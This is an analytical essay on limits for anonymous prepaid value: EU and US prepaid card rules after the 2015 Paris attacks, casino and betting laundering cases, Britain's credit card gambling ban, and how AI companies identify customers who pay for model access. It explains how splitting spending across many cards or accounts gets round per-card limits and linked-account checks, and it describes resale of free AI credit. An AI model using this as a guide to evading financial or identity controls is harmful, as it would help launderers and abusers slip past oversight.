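On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris. The Commission reported that investigators had found that the group paid for rental cars and for flats in the suburb of Alfortville with a reloadable prepaid card issued in the EU. Someone had reloaded the card many times, with more than €750 each time. Investigators could see the reloads, but they could not tell who held the card because the issuer had not identified the holder.

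This account is hard to reconcile with the rules of the time. Four reloads of €750 in one calendar year would have come to €3,000, enough to require a check. Perhaps only a few reloads were that large, or they fell in different years, or the issuer missed the limit, but the Commission did not say. Its other example came from a Belgian newspaper, which had reported that Salah Abdeslam, one of the attackers, used an anonymous prepaid card to travel around Europe before his arrest.

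It is also unclear what an identity check would have changed. The press reported soon after the attacks that Abdeslam had hired one of the cars in his own name, so he might well have given it to a card issuer too. The police could then have linked the payments to him sooner, but the issuer would have stopped him only if his name had been on a list it checked.

Policymakers moved faster than investigators. A week after the attacks, EU ministers asked the Commission to act on prepaid products, according to FinTech Futures' *Balancing Digital Money, Counter-Terrorism and the Future of E-Money in Europe*. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, said the attacks had "highlighted the misuse of prepaid cards", but according to Electronic Payments International, FATF still needed to examine whether its standards had to change. The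 Commission promised new rules in February 2016 and proposed them in July.

The Prepaid International Forum's *Position on the Proposed Amendments to the Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive* (2016) objected that the fourth directive had not yet taken effect, so nobody could know whether it was enough. The forum represents card companies and had an obvious interest in delay, but the facts of the case support its objection. A card that took reloads of €750 would have exceeded the fourth directive's limit of €250, so the EU had already closed the gap that the Paris card exposed, at least on paper, six months before the attacks. The forum also cited a British government assessment from October 2015 that rated the risk of terrorist financing through e-money as low.

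The Commission admitted that it could not quantify misuse, and it could not reliably size the anonymous market either. It valued that market at about €11 billion a year in one place and €5.4 billion in another. The larger figure is 57% of all prepaid spending, but the Commission calculated that anonymous share for general-purpose cards. The smaller figure appears to be the value of all general-purpose cards, anonymous or not, which would put the anonymous portion at about €3 billion.

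Some of the evidence was hearsay, such as a story police officers told about a card from a Central American country that had reached Europe with $250,000 on it. The industry called this a legend, and the Commission found no public evidence for it. Statewatch's *Money laundering and terrorist financing* quotes a European Parliament briefing that found some useful evidence in the prepaid card section of the Commission's assessment, but also weaknesses in how the Commission had defined its options and drawn some of its conclusions.

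There was still a case for acting, because renting a flat and a few cars costs so little that terrorist logistics would never show up in statistics on a market worth billions. The Commission argued that the EU should close such gaps before anyone exploited them. This is a reasonable argument for a precaution with few drawbacks, but it would justify almost any limit, so it is no help in choosing between €250, €150 and zero.

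### The fifth directive and the 2027 rules

The Commission had considered requiring identity checks on every card from the first euro, but feared that issuers would abandon low-value cards and customers would turn to cash, which is far harder to trace. It proposed instead to cut the limit for anonymous use in shops to €150 and ban anonymous use online, as FinTech Futures' *EC AML Proposal Would Ban Anonymous Use of Prepaid Cards Online* reported. Online users looked easier to identify because they could enter their details at the keyboard they were already using.

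The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/843* (2018), known as the fifth anti-money-laundering directive, was milder in its final form. It required identification for an online payment only if the payment exceeded €50. It also cut the limit on cash withdrawals to €50 and removed the option for countries to set a €500 threshold. Countries had until January 2020 to apply most of the directive.

The Commission itself expected the cut to €150 to have little economic effect. Shops mostly sold cards of €10 to €100, and in most markets non-reloadable cards seldom held more than €150. The new limit stopped issuers from offering larger anonymous cards, but few people had been buying them. The €50 limit online had more effect because it applied whenever a cardholder wanted to spend more than €50 at once.

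Under the fifth directive, a merchant's bank may also accept an anonymous card from outside the EU only if the card meets equivalent requirements, and a country may refuse such cards completely. These rules are difficult to enforce because the merchant's bank can tell which issuer a card comes from but probably cannot see whether that issuer checked the holder's passport.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation replaces these rules in July 2027 and applies directly in every member country. The Commission's draft had no exemption for prepaid cards. In 2023 trade associations campaigned to keep an exemption, with the European Parliament's support, and lawmakers restored it in a narrower form. The European Union's *Article 19 Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024) lets supervisors exempt a card that cannot be reloaded and holds at most €150. The card must be usable only with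 the issuer or within a network of service providers, and its balance must not be exchangeable for cash or cryptocurrency.

| Rules | Non-reloadable card | Reloadable card | Cash without a check | Online without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | €250, or €500 for domestic payments | €2,500 a year | Under €1,000 a year | No separate limit |
| 2015 | €250, or €500 if usable in one country only | €250 a month, one country only | Up to €100 | No separate limit |
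| 2018 | €150 | €150 a month, one country only | Up to €50 | Up to €50 per payment |
| 2024, applying from July 2027 | €150, issuer or network only | None | None | No separate limit |

The new rules therefore end the exemption for reloadable cards and probably for most open-loop cards, depending on how broadly supervisors interpret "network". They are looser for gift cards, which someone could use online for the full €150. Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes* notes that technical standards will list the risk factors supervisors must weigh. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority published draft standards on due diligence in February 2026, but their wording may still change.

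### The American rule

The United States mainly restricted what an anonymous card could do. In July 2011, FinCEN issued its prepaid access rule, which Congress had called for two years earlier. Under the rule, the companies behind a card programme choose one company among them as its "provider". The provider registers with FinCEN, collects each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and keeps the records for five years after the card is last used.

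A programme is exempt if its cards can hold no more than $1,000 and nobody can load, spend or withdraw more than that in a day. The cards also must not work abroad, allow transfers between users, or accept reloads from outside the banking system, such as cash paid in at a shop. Closed-loop cards are exempt up to $2,000 a day. Cards for government benefits and certain health expenses are exempt, as are payroll cards that meet the same three conditions on use. The rule also places duties on some shops, mainly when they sell one person more than $10,000 of prepaid value in a day.

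Banks issue most American prepaid cards and are subject to a separate identification rule, which the banking regulators explained how to apply in March 2016. A reloadable general-purpose card counts as an account, so the bank must identify the holder regardless of the amount on the card. Banks can sell non-reloadable cards anonymously because those do not count as accounts.

Spending $3,000 takes three exempt American cards, while spending €3,000 in Europe takes twenty. But the American cards can't be used for one of the main abuses the FATF described, in which someone loads a card at home and a partner withdraws the money from cash machines abroad. The American rule, unlike EU law, also covers large gift cards. However, an exempt American card could still pay for a motel and a rental car in the United States, and the European limits are tighter for those purchases.

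### The arithmetic of small cards

People can get around a limit on each card by structuring, which means splitting the amount across several cards. Spending an amount *A* with cards that hold up to *T* takes *A/T* cards, rounded up. For €3,000, that is 12 cards at €250, 20 at €150 or 60 at €50. Under Germany's €100 limit, it would take 30 cards in a single month, or one card a month for two and a half years.

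Buying the extra cards takes time and money. Suppose each card takes ten minutes to buy and carries a €5 fee. Twelve cards then take two hours and cost €60, twenty take three hours and twenty minutes and cost €100, and sixty take ten hours and cost €300. That would deter a teenager buying a video game, but a money launderer would pay more than 10% of the amount laundered for many other methods. A group can also split the purchases among its members.

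The fifth directive's €50 limit applies to each online payment, not to each card, so someone with €3,000 to spend online needs 20 cards but has to make 60 payments. The limit makes a large difference when a purchase cannot be divided. A hotel that charges €120 for a room will not normally accept three payments of €40 from anonymous cards, so the limit usually blocks the booking. Credit for using an AI model is easy to divide, so a cap per account would make buyers do more work without stopping them from buying the same total.

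A limit on each card stops someone from splitting their spending across cards only if the issuer can link the cards. Suppose each card has an independent 5% chance of being linked to the same buyer, perhaps because they activated it with the same phone as an earlier one. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* cards, or 46% for 12 cards, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. A lower limit gives the issuer more chances to link the cards because the buyer needs more of them, but it doesn't help if the chance for each card is zero.

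Issuers have ways to detect one person using several cards, mostly online. According to the Prepaid International Forum, issuers' systems can link several transactions to one computer or phone and block that device without knowing who owns it. This would stop an ordinary customer who activates twenty cards at home, but it would not help much against a buyer who uses each card in a different shop. An issuer also would not normally see the cards its competitors sold, so a buyer who split twenty purchases evenly among four issuers would look to each like a customer with five cards.

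The law has done little to stop people from using several cards to get around the limit. The European exemption caps how much each card may hold but not how many cards a person may own. It also requires issuers to monitor transactions well enough to detect suspicious ones, so they have to decide for themselves how many cards are too many.

The Commission made the more modest claim that lower limits would force criminals to use more cards, giving the police a better chance of finding them. Dogs can be trained to smell a bundle of banknotes, but they cannot detect money held on a card. An officer who finds a single reloadable card cannot tell how much money it gives access to, but would at least have reason to be suspicious of twenty cards in a glove compartment.

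### Whether abuse fell

No one can say how much the limits reduced abuse, because there was no baseline measurement. In 2017, 2019 and 2022, the Commission published EU-wide risk assessments that cover e-money. In these, officials and experts use police cases and the views of supervisors and industry to score how much criminals want to use a product and how exposed it is. The scores are judgments rather than counts of misused cards, so a better score might mean less abuse, or only that the experts thought well of the new rules.

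Countries had to apply the fourth directive by June 2017 and the fifth by January 2020, and two months later the pandemic moved a great deal of shopping online. These changes came so close together that even a reliable series of police cases could not have separated their effects.

The FATF's 2010 report on new payment methods described 18 cases of money laundering with prepaid cards. It sorted its cases into three patterns: launderers who put money in through other people, including nominees; launderers who took advantage of never meeting the provider; and providers or employees who took part in the crime. An anonymity limit only partly addresses the second pattern and does nothing about a nominee who passes the check. The FATF's 2013 guidance added that people can easily hand a card to someone unknown to the issuer.

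These reports are useful for learning how criminals use cards, but they cannot show a trend, because governments choose which cases to submit and submit more when a subject is in the news. The 2015 follow-up report on terrorist financing described cards replacing travellers' cheques as a way to move money abroad, again without estimating the amounts.

Displacement is likely, but it too has gone largely unmeasured. The Prepaid International Forum warned in 2016 that customers would move to closed-loop cards from hotel chains and car-hire companies, whose issuers had no duty to identify or monitor anyone. It claimed that such unregulated products already had more than 70% of the gift-card market in most EU countries. The forum was lobbying, but its argument is sound, because the EU tightened the rules on one kind of card and left a close substitute alone. A terrorist can pay for a hotel room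 with the chain's own gift card nearly as easily as with a general prepaid card, and in a shop the simplest substitute is cash.

The EU has been more open about the failure of another limit, the fourth directive's requirement that shops taking more than €10,000 in cash carry out customer due diligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) describes this as ineffective because traders understood the requirements poorly, supervision was lacking and few reports came in. The EU replaced the duty for most traders with a ban on larger cash payments. Prepaid limits are easier to supervise because a few issuers build them into their systems, whereas the cash rule depended on a great many shopkeepers. A supervisor can test whether a card refuses a €60 online payment, which makes the limit enforceable in the sense used earlier, though this gives little indication of whether the person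 then paid in some other way.

The industry's gloomier forecasts did not come true either. In 2016 the Prepaid International Forum said a proposed ban on using anonymous prepaid cards online threatened the survival of companies that issued low-value cards. Lawmakers instead allowed anonymous online payments of up to €50. EuroCommerce's *Will low-value gift cards survive the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation?* (2023) defended that regime as "widely used and well-working" and estimated that 50 to 70 million Europeans had used an exempt product the year before. The estimate comes from associations that wanted to keep the exemption, and it cannot show what a complete ban would have done, but it suggests that the lower limits did not affect most legitimate buyers.

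### People without bank accounts

Opponents of identification have consistently argued that prepaid cards help people whom banks do not serve. Some buyers are students, unemployed or on low incomes, and a card lets them shop online without a bank account. One large card scheme told the Commission that 20% of buyers of its non-reloadable card later asked to make it reloadable, which requires a fuller relationship with the issuer. An identity check at the first purchase might deter them before they reached that stage.

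The Commission accepted part of this. It rated identity checks on all cards from the first euro as the worst option for financial inclusion, and the fifth directive's preamble acknowledges that general-purpose cards have legitimate uses. Its main reply was that cards can be convenient without being anonymous. Many of the cards that matter most to poor people are not anonymous. A welfare office that pays benefits onto a card already knows who the recipient is, and the issuer can rely on the office's records. In 2016 the British Treasury counted 141 local authorities that paid benefits this way.

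Anonymous cards are also a poor replacement for a bank account. A card that holds €100 and cannot be reloaded cannot be used to receive a salary or pay rent. Reloadable cards can, and the Commission thought their issuers should follow the same rules as banks. EU countries have had to offer legal residents a basic bank account since 2016, which weakens the case for an anonymous substitute.

That last reply fails for people who cannot prove who they are, since banks must identify the holders of basic accounts too. EuroCommerce and its allies also made a separate privacy argument that applies to everyone. They expected customers not to buy gift cards if the cashier asked for their details, and they noted that 95% of retailers are small or medium-sized businesses, which would have had to store those details securely. The 2024 regulation meets this objection for gift cards. From July 2027, someone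 with neither a bank account nor an identity document will still be able to buy a gift card where the national supervisor allows it, but not a reloadable card.

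## Gambling vouchers and casino credit

Casinos and bookmakers issue closed-loop value too, but unlike most gift-card issuers, they let customers turn it back into money, which launderers want. They must also identify many of their customers. Their record is therefore a good test of how much it helps when one company can see value being both bought and used.

### Tickets from gaming machines

A customer feeds banknotes into a slot machine and plays. When they stop, many machines print a ticket with a barcode and an amount instead of paying out cash. The customer can put the ticket into another slot machine or exchange it for cash at a cashier or redemption machine. If the amounts are small, nobody has to learn the customer's name.

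The ticket shows what the operator owes, but not how much of it the customer won. Suppose someone puts in £1,000 and stakes £20 on a machine that pays back 90% of stakes. On average, they will leave with a ticket for £998. If their bank asks about the money, they can claim they won it. A payout to a debit card makes the claim more convincing, because the bank statement shows money arriving from a licensed gambling company.

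The operator could notice this because its machines count the cash, the stakes and the tickets. Software could easily flag that the customer in this example staked only 2% of the money. The Gambling Commission's guidance for British casinos, *The prevention of money laundering and combating the financing of terrorism*, explains that machines which take and pay cash produce no records that a casino can attribute to a customer, whereas ticket machines may. Redemption machines, however, make this harder to notice, because they replace a cashier who might have asked a question.

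The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, scores laundering risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3. In *The 2026 money laundering and terrorist financing risks* (2026), it gives ticket machines used with redemption machines in casinos a 4 (medium) and electronic roulette used with the same equipment a 6 (high). Like the EU's scores for prepaid cards, these are officials' judgments, not counts of crimes.

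The same document describes a customer who loaded £4,000 in cash into a betting shop's self-service terminal and asked for it to be paid to their debit card. An operator can prevent this by paying money out only by the route it came in. The Commission calls this a "closed-loop system", but "same-route rule" is a clearer name because the rule limits how customers are paid rather than where they can spend. In another case, investigators found that an operator could not work out each customer's overall spending from its monitoring reports on one category of slot machine.

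### Casino chips

A casino customer buys chips with cash at a gaming table or at the cashier's desk, known as the cage. Ordinary chips carry no name, so someone other than the buyer can cash them in. If the casino pays by cheque or bank transfer, the money appears to come from gambling. Dealers, cage staff and cameras help the casino spot a customer who buys many chips and hardly plays, but it has more trouble detecting customers who pass chips to one another in the car park.

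The Cullen Commission, a public inquiry into money laundering in British Columbia, reported in 2022 that the province's casinos had accepted nearly C$1.2 billion in cash transactions of C$10,000 or more in 2014. These included 1,881 buy-ins of C$100,000 or more, an average of more than five a day. Much of the cash came from underground lenders, who supplied it to wealthy gamblers and collected repayment elsewhere, often in China. The lenders got rid of criminal cash as soon as the gamblers accepted it, so the scheme worked even if the gamblers lost everything.

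Customers were bringing in bundles of C$20 notes, which casinos could notice without sophisticated software. Staff reported many of these transactions to the authorities, but the casinos still took the money. In January 2018 the province began requiring customers to show where cash of C$10,000 or more had come from before they received any chips. The rule covered the money as well as the person. Large cash buy-ins, which had been declining since 2015, then fell sharply.

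### Codes bought with cash

Online bookmakers cannot take banknotes, so some have accepted codes that customers buy with cash in a shop. The customer types the code into a betting account, and the bookmaker credits the amount. Alternatively, a terminal in the shop takes the cash and credits the account directly. After a few bets, the customer withdraws the balance to a bank account as though it were winnings.

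Each business sees a different part of the transaction. The shopkeeper sees the buyer but usually has no reason to take a name. The voucher company knows where it sold the code and which bookmaker accepted it. The bookmaker has a name on the account but does not know who paid cash for the code. It is still best placed to notice a problem, because it can see that forty codes have gone into one account. The balance in the betting account is closed-loop, but the code is not strictly so if several bookmakers accept it.

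AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator, sued the Australian arm of Entain, the owner of Ladbrokes, in December 2024. According to AUSTRAC's *Amended Concise Statement* (2025), customers could fund accounts with vouchers, prepaid cards, and cash paid in at newsagents, pubs and petrol stations. AUSTRAC alleged that Entain had no appropriate daily or weekly limits on these deposits and could not reliably detect money paid in by someone other than the account holder. It also alleged that Entain let some customers open accounts under false names to "protect their privacy" and listed them on a "pseudonym register".

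Entain stopped accepting vouchers at the start of 2023. It dropped prepaid cards and shop terminals in June 2024, six months before AUSTRAC went to court. Customers could still use other payment methods, such as bank transfers and debit cards, which can usually be traced to a bank that has identified someone.

### When a gambler has to give a name

The Financial Action Task Force expects casinos to identify customers whose transactions reach US$3,000 or €3,000. EU law sets the threshold at €2,000 for gambling generally and allows the check to take place when the customer places a stake, when they collect winnings, or both. Britain's 2017 regulations applied the €2,000 threshold to casinos at both points, and buying chips counts as staking. In Canada, casinos must identify anyone who pays in or collects C$10,000 or more in cash.

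British betting shops, bingo halls and arcades are outside those regulations, but they must follow their licence conditions and the general law on proceeds of crime, which leave each operator to decide when to ask questions. Since May 2019, online operators licensed in Britain have had to verify a customer's name, address and date of birth before letting them gamble, so the thresholds matter mostly to people who gamble in person.

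A check at purchase stops an unidentified person from getting anything of value, but it also inconveniences people who only want to gamble £50. A check at cash-out affects fewer people, and the operator still holds their money. However, it comes after any dirty cash has gone in, and an operator that took deposits without question could unfairly delay paying honest winners by demanding documents. British licence rules therefore forbid operators from holding up a withdrawal to get information they could reasonably have requested earlier, unless another law requires it.

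Cash-out checks also miss customers who never cash out, such as a drug dealer who gambles away £10,000. The British government's latest national risk assessment, which the Gambling Commission cites, found that laundering through licensed casinos most often consists of criminals spending their proceeds for fun. Buyers of prepaid AI credit likewise spend it on answers and do not normally turn it back into cash, so an AI company would have to check identity at purchase or during use.

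The Commission also gives its highest risk score, 9, to casinos whose internal triggers for extra checks depend mainly on how much a customer loses. Losses are a sensible way to spot addiction, but a launderer tries to lose very little. A customer who deposits £50,000 and withdraws £49,000 has lost only £1,000 and might never reach the trigger.

### Britain's ban on gambling with credit cards

In April 2020 Britain banned licensed gambling operators from accepting credit cards, online or in person, except for lottery tickets bought in ordinary shops. Other ways to pay remained available. The ban was meant to stop people from gambling with borrowed money, not to identify them, but it is a useful test of what happens when people lose one way to pay and have close substitutes.

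The evaluation began by listing the conditions the credit card ban needed to succeed. Operators would have to comply, electronic wallets would have to block money from credit cards, and gamblers would have to avoid switching to payday loans, loan sharks or unlicensed websites. The Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* (2021) checked these assumptions against a quarterly online survey of about 1,500 gamblers, more detailed research with 29 people, and information from one large bank.

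NatCen, a social research institute, then carried out the full evaluation. Its *Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban* compared five waves of the survey from before the ban with two from after it, and drew on 34 interviews with gamblers, people affected by someone else's gambling, and organisations. The evaluation had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country at once. The first pandemic lockdown had also become law 19 days before the ban, so it is very hard to say what caused any change.

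Operators complied. At the bank that supplied data, credit-card payments to gambling companies fell to a very low level. The bank saw no jump in cash withdrawals or money transfers among customers who had gambled on credit. A few wallet payments got through at first because some gambling companies had registered under the wrong business code, but they soon corrected this.

The survey found 131 people who had gambled with a credit card before the ban. Of these, 49% said the ban had led them to gamble with their own money, and 15% said it had led them to other kinds of borrowing. The sample was small and the answers relied on memory, but they suggest that more people stopped borrowing to gamble than switched to another kind of borrowing. Both just before the ban and a year later, 2% of all gamblers used payday loans and 3% used overdrafts.

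Some people kept gambling on credit indirectly. A 52-year-old man moved money from his credit card to his current account and then paid by debit card. "I just present it differently to the provider," he told the researchers. The Commission accepted that it could not extend the ban to people who withdrew cash on a credit card and gambled with it, because neither the operator nor the bank can trace that money. The ban can be enforced against operators because they can see what kind of card a customer uses, but it cannot be enforced against gamblers who first turn their credit into cash or a bank balance.

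The UK ban on gambling with credit cards seems to have worked least well on the people it was meant to help. NatCen found that people with few or no gambling problems were more likely to report cutting down on credit than people with moderate or severe ones. Most gamblers said their borrowing had not changed. Payment Expert's *NatCen finds UK gambling credit card ban had little impact on borrowing* (2024) reports that 6% of gamblers had used a credit card in the year to March 2020 and 8% in the year to March 2021. Taken at face value, these figures suggest the ban had no effect, but the survey could not separate banned payments from lottery ticket purchases, which were still allowed on credit.

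The Commission found no sign that the ban had pushed gamblers to unlicensed sites. It admitted that this is weak evidence, because someone who knowingly uses an illegal site has little reason to tell the regulator.

Australia banned credit cards for online gambling in June 2024. *Gambling with money you don’t have*, an e61 Institute study of the ban, used bank transactions, which are better data than people's recollections. It found a modest fall in online sports betting, due more to inconvenience than to the loss of credit, as The Straight's *Credit card ban makes small dent in online gambling spend* reported. Only 2% of credit-card accounts had been used for gambling before the ban. The study covered just six weeks after the ban, so it cannot show whether gamblers later got used to paying another way.

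Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and banned the machines completely in 2007. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* found that gambling on foreign websites and women's gambling in bingo halls rose afterwards, but both increases were much smaller than the fall in slot-machine play. Unlike British gamblers, who only needed a different card, Norwegian slot players had to take up a different kind of gambling.

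### When the issuer can see both ends

Closed-loop value is easier to police than value that can be spent anywhere, because its issuer sees both the purchase and the use. The issuer of a general prepaid card can see that the holder paid a hotel €120, but not who stayed there. A casino can see the cash received, the bets and the payout, and it can refuse to pay. It can also change the rules for its own chips or tickets without asking thousands of shops to cooperate.

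This advantage depends on the issuer connecting its records. In one of the Gambling Commission's cases, a customer deposited about £40,000 over six months through accounts in five people's names. The operator received every deposit, but each account, averaging about £8,000, would have looked fairly modest on its own. Another customer, whom an operator had blocked on suspicion of laundering, was able to open a new account because small differences in the sign-up details got past the operator's checks. The Commission gives weak controls on linked accounts a score of 9 in online casinos and online betting.

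The Entain case is a harder test because the company had already noticed the suspicious activity. AUSTRAC identified 17 high-risk customers and said that Entain had filed at least one suspicion report on each of them. It alleged that Entain kept serving them without proper checks. Over six years they deposited more than A$152 million and withdrew more than A$105 million. If Entain had reported a customer in the previous six months and the same activity was continuing, its procedures did not require another round of enhanced checks.

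Money probably explains much of this. The 17 customers deposited about A$47 million more than they withdrew, and Entain would have kept most of the difference. AUSTRAC also noted that Entain paid commission to the managers who looked after customers, which gave them a reason not to ask where the money came from. British Columbia's casinos had a similar conflict of interest, because suspicious buy-ins were also very large sales.

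Australian courts have tried to change that calculation with penalties. AUSTRAC lists penalties of A$45 million against the betting company Tabcorp in 2017, A$450 million against Crown's casinos in 2023 and A$67 million against SkyCity Adelaide in 2024. In October 2026 the Federal Court ordered the Star casino group to pay A$260 million (Evans, 2026, *The Star Entertainment Group to pay AU$260 million penalty*). Entain's *Preliminary agreement reached with AUSTRAC* sets out a proposed penalty of A$185 million plus costs, which Entain's board and the court must still approve.

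The penalty would be about four times the money the 17 customers left with Entain, but less than 2% of the A$11 billion that all of Entain's Australian customers deposited between 2019 and mid-2024. It would also come eight years after the alleged breaches began. They began 21 months after Tabcorp's penalty, so that penalty had not been enough to make Entain fix its controls.

Like a casino, an AI company that sells credit for its own models sees both the sale and the use, and it may be just as reluctant to lose a customer who spends heavily.

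## Paying for AI access without giving a name

AI companies rely on banks to check cardholders' identities, but they receive very little of the bank's information about a customer when that customer pays.

### What a card payment reveals

Suppose Maria, a freelance programmer, buys $50 of API credit from an AI company with her debit card. She types the card number, expiry date, security code, a name and a billing address into the company's checkout page. A payment processor, which handles card payments for online businesses, sends these details through the card network to Maria's bank, and the bank approves or declines the payment.

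The bank may also check the security code, postcode and street address against its records if the business collected them, according to *Card verification checks*, a guide from the large payment processor Stripe. The business learns whether each detail matched, but not the correct address if the one given was wrong. Most American, Canadian and British cards support the street address check, but many others do not, and payments through Apple Pay don't require the security code. A failed check may not stop the payment, because a bank can approve a charge with only the card number and expiry date, as WooCommerce's *Why was a charge successful despite an AVS or CVC mismatch?* explains. The business can set its own rules to refuse payments that fail a check.

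A card payment includes the cardholder's name, but usually nobody checks it. Stripe's *Cardholder name in payments* notes that a payment can go through with a misspelled name, and that the name may belong to an authorised user instead of the account owner. Maria could enter her initials or the name of her business.

Businesses can now pay for a better check. Adyen, another processor, announced in *Verify cardholder names with Name Validation* (2025) that its clients could ask the issuing bank whether a customer's name matched the one on file. The bank answers "match", "partial match" or "no match". Each answer costs 0.10 (Adyen does not give the currency), a small fraction of the cost of a full identity check. According to Adyen's *Name validation*, the service covers only Visa and Mastercard payments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe, and the bank has to support it. Checkout.com,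 a competitor, does not validate cardholder names, according to its help page *Does Checkout.com validate cardholder names?*

Matching a customer's name to the name on their card account is the closest an AI company can get to using the bank's own identity check. It does not prove that the cardholder is the person at the keyboard, because a thief who has the card can read the name on it. The match would be more useful alongside a passport check, because someone using another person's passport would then also need a payment card in that person's name.

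Even without a name, the card helps link accounts. Stripe gives each card number a unique code, so a business can see when two customers pay with the same card. The AI company can treat forty accounts that share one card as one customer, but it would probably mistake one person with five cards for five people.

The card also gives some evidence of location. OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?* requires a card from a bank in a country or region that OpenAI supports. The test is crude, since people keep their cards when they move, but it may be fairer to emigrants than a passport check. A Russian who lives in New Zealand and pays with a New Zealand bank card has probably dealt with a bank there.

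OpenAI learns even less about a customer who subscribes through its mobile app. Apple or Google then manages the subscription, according to OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing*, and presumably keeps the card details.

### Refusing prepaid cards

Stripe's *Find the type of card a customer is using* shows that businesses can see whether a card is credit, debit or prepaid, though the type is sometimes unknown. OpenAI does not accept prepaid cards for API credit, but in November 2025 Anthropic's *What payment methods can I use?* listed credit, debit and prepaid cards as the only ways to pay.

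Refusing prepaid cards mainly helps investigators trace payments, since a card bought with cash may lead them to a shop instead of a bank that knows who the holder is. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the checkout can reject the card automatically.

"Prepaid" describes how a card is funded and doesn't show whether anyone has identified the holder. Banks or welfare offices know who holds many prepaid cards. In a 2023 OpenAI forum thread, *Credit cards getting rejected*, one user had seen reports that OpenAI refused cards from app-based banks because they counted as prepaid. This is hearsay, but the mistake is plausible, and those banks also have to identify their customers.

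How much harm this does depends on how many honest customers use prepaid cards, a figure neither company has published. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 API customers plan serious misuse. Forty of them would pay with a prepaid card, as would 5% of the other customers, or 4,995 people. A ban on prepaid cards would turn away 5,035 customers, fewer than 1% of whom meant harm. If half of the 40 then used an ordinary card instead, the company would have refused about 250 honest customers for each misuser it stopped. The ratio would be much lower if misusers relied heavily on prepaid cards and had no other way to pay.

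Some of the people it refuses have no bank account, and others don't want to use theirs. *Request for prepaid gift cards or credit-based ChatGPT subscriptions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, argued that prepaid options would suit people who worry about card fraud, parents, and students on a budget.

An AI company could instead accept a prepaid card if the issuer confirmed the customer's name. An anonymous card would presumably fail this check because the issuer has no name to compare, unless it recorded whatever name the buyer typed when activating the card. European banks that process payments for merchants will need a similar test, because from July 2027 the European Union will forbid them to accept anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU, except for types classified as low-risk under technical standards.

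### Prepaid credit, gifts and free trials

API customers often pay before they use the model, which makes the AI company the issuer of a prepaid instrument. The credit is strictly closed-loop, meaning customers can spend it only with the company that issued it. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* forbid customers to sell, give away or trade their credit, and OpenAI refunds it only where the law requires, so the company's concern is misuse of the model rather than money laundering.

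A company that sells prepaid AI credit is in a good position to notice misuse. Suppose a new account buys $500 of credit and spends it overnight on 200,000 similar questions. The company can see both the purchase and the pattern, and it can ask for identification while some of the credit remains. OpenAI's terms let it suspend a customer's balance. A shop that takes an anonymous prepaid card can't do this once the customer has left with the goods.

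Customers who pay anonymously can be easier to identify from their prompts than from their payment. People paste in letters with their names on them, or code from their employer.

Monitoring customers' requests works less well when each request looks harmless. Distillation may consist of ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, so the company has to notice how many there are. Like a casino, it can do that only if it connects its records across accounts. Reading requests also intrudes on the privacy of customers who have done nothing wrong, perhaps more than asking for their names would.

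OpenAI now has four kinds of prepaid value, and it learns different things from each.

| Product | Who pays | Who can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credit | The customer, by credit or debit card | The account that bought it | Normally one year |
| Gift card, $15 to $250 | A buyer in the United States, through a retailer | Whoever redeems the code first | None |
| Gifted ChatGPT credits | A Plus or Pro subscriber | Whoever opens the claim link first | 30 days to claim, then usually 12 months |
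| Promotional credit | Nobody | The account that received it | Normally one year |

OpenAI's gift cards work only in the United States, and the holder must add the full value to a single ChatGPT account. The balance can buy subscriptions and usage credits but is separate from prepaid API billing. According to OpenAI, some checkouts do not ask for another payment method if the balance covers the full price. In those cases OpenAI has no bank card for the subscriber, but it still has their account details, internet address and usage. Each gift card also has a serial number that the retailer might be able to match to an order, and because OpenAI currently sells the cards digitally, the retailer will usually have a payment record.

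American law mostly leaves OpenAI to set its own limits on gift cards, because a $250 card is far below the $2,000 a day at which the federal prepaid rule starts to cover closed-loop value. OpenAI caps both the account balance and the amount a user can load in a day, and spending the money does not reset the daily limit. This prevents a user from redeeming many gift cards on one account in an afternoon, though someone could still split them across several accounts to avoid the limits.

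Gifted credits leave a clearer trail, since OpenAI knows who bought the gift and which account claimed it. The buyer receives a link and may send it to anyone. OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT* warns that entering the recipient's email address does not reserve the gift for that person. The payment card identifies the buyer, who may never use the credits. But if one subscriber sends gifts to forty strangers, OpenAI can see all forty accounts. OpenAI also reserves the right to ask for more verification before letting someone buy or claim a gift.

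An AI company learns least about customers who use free credit, because they make no payment. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes sellers who register many accounts and resell the free credit. It also reports that pools of accounts, including stolen ones, offer access at 5% to 30% of the official price. At those prices, $10 of free credit would sell for 50 cents to $3. If the company allows three accounts per phone number, each number is worth $1.50 to $9 to the seller, and the scheme loses money if a number costs more than that. The company can make the scheme unprofitable by offering less free credit or by requiring something that costs more than a phone number.

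OpenAI warns that trials may require a payment method even if the customer has enough gift card balance. One reason to ask for a card that may never be charged is that it can prevent one person from claiming the same trial repeatedly.

### Crypto payments and wallet logins

A cryptocurrency payment moves a digital token from one address to another on a public ledger called a blockchain. Anyone can look up the amount and both addresses, but the ledger contains no names. Anthropic's payment page allowed only cards, and OpenAI accepts only credit and debit cards for API credit, so people who want to pay in crypto have to use a gateway.

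Huxiu describes one gateway that a cryptocurrency entrepreneur launched on 1 May 2026. Users log in with a crypto wallet and pay without giving a name. It offered access to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Chinese models with a single key, gave new users free points, and offered a discount for paying in a stablecoin, a token whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. On 7 May the founder claimed more than 1.7 million registered users. Huxiu puts the total above 2 million in early July, with a peak of 18.69 billion tokens in one day. (Models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word.)

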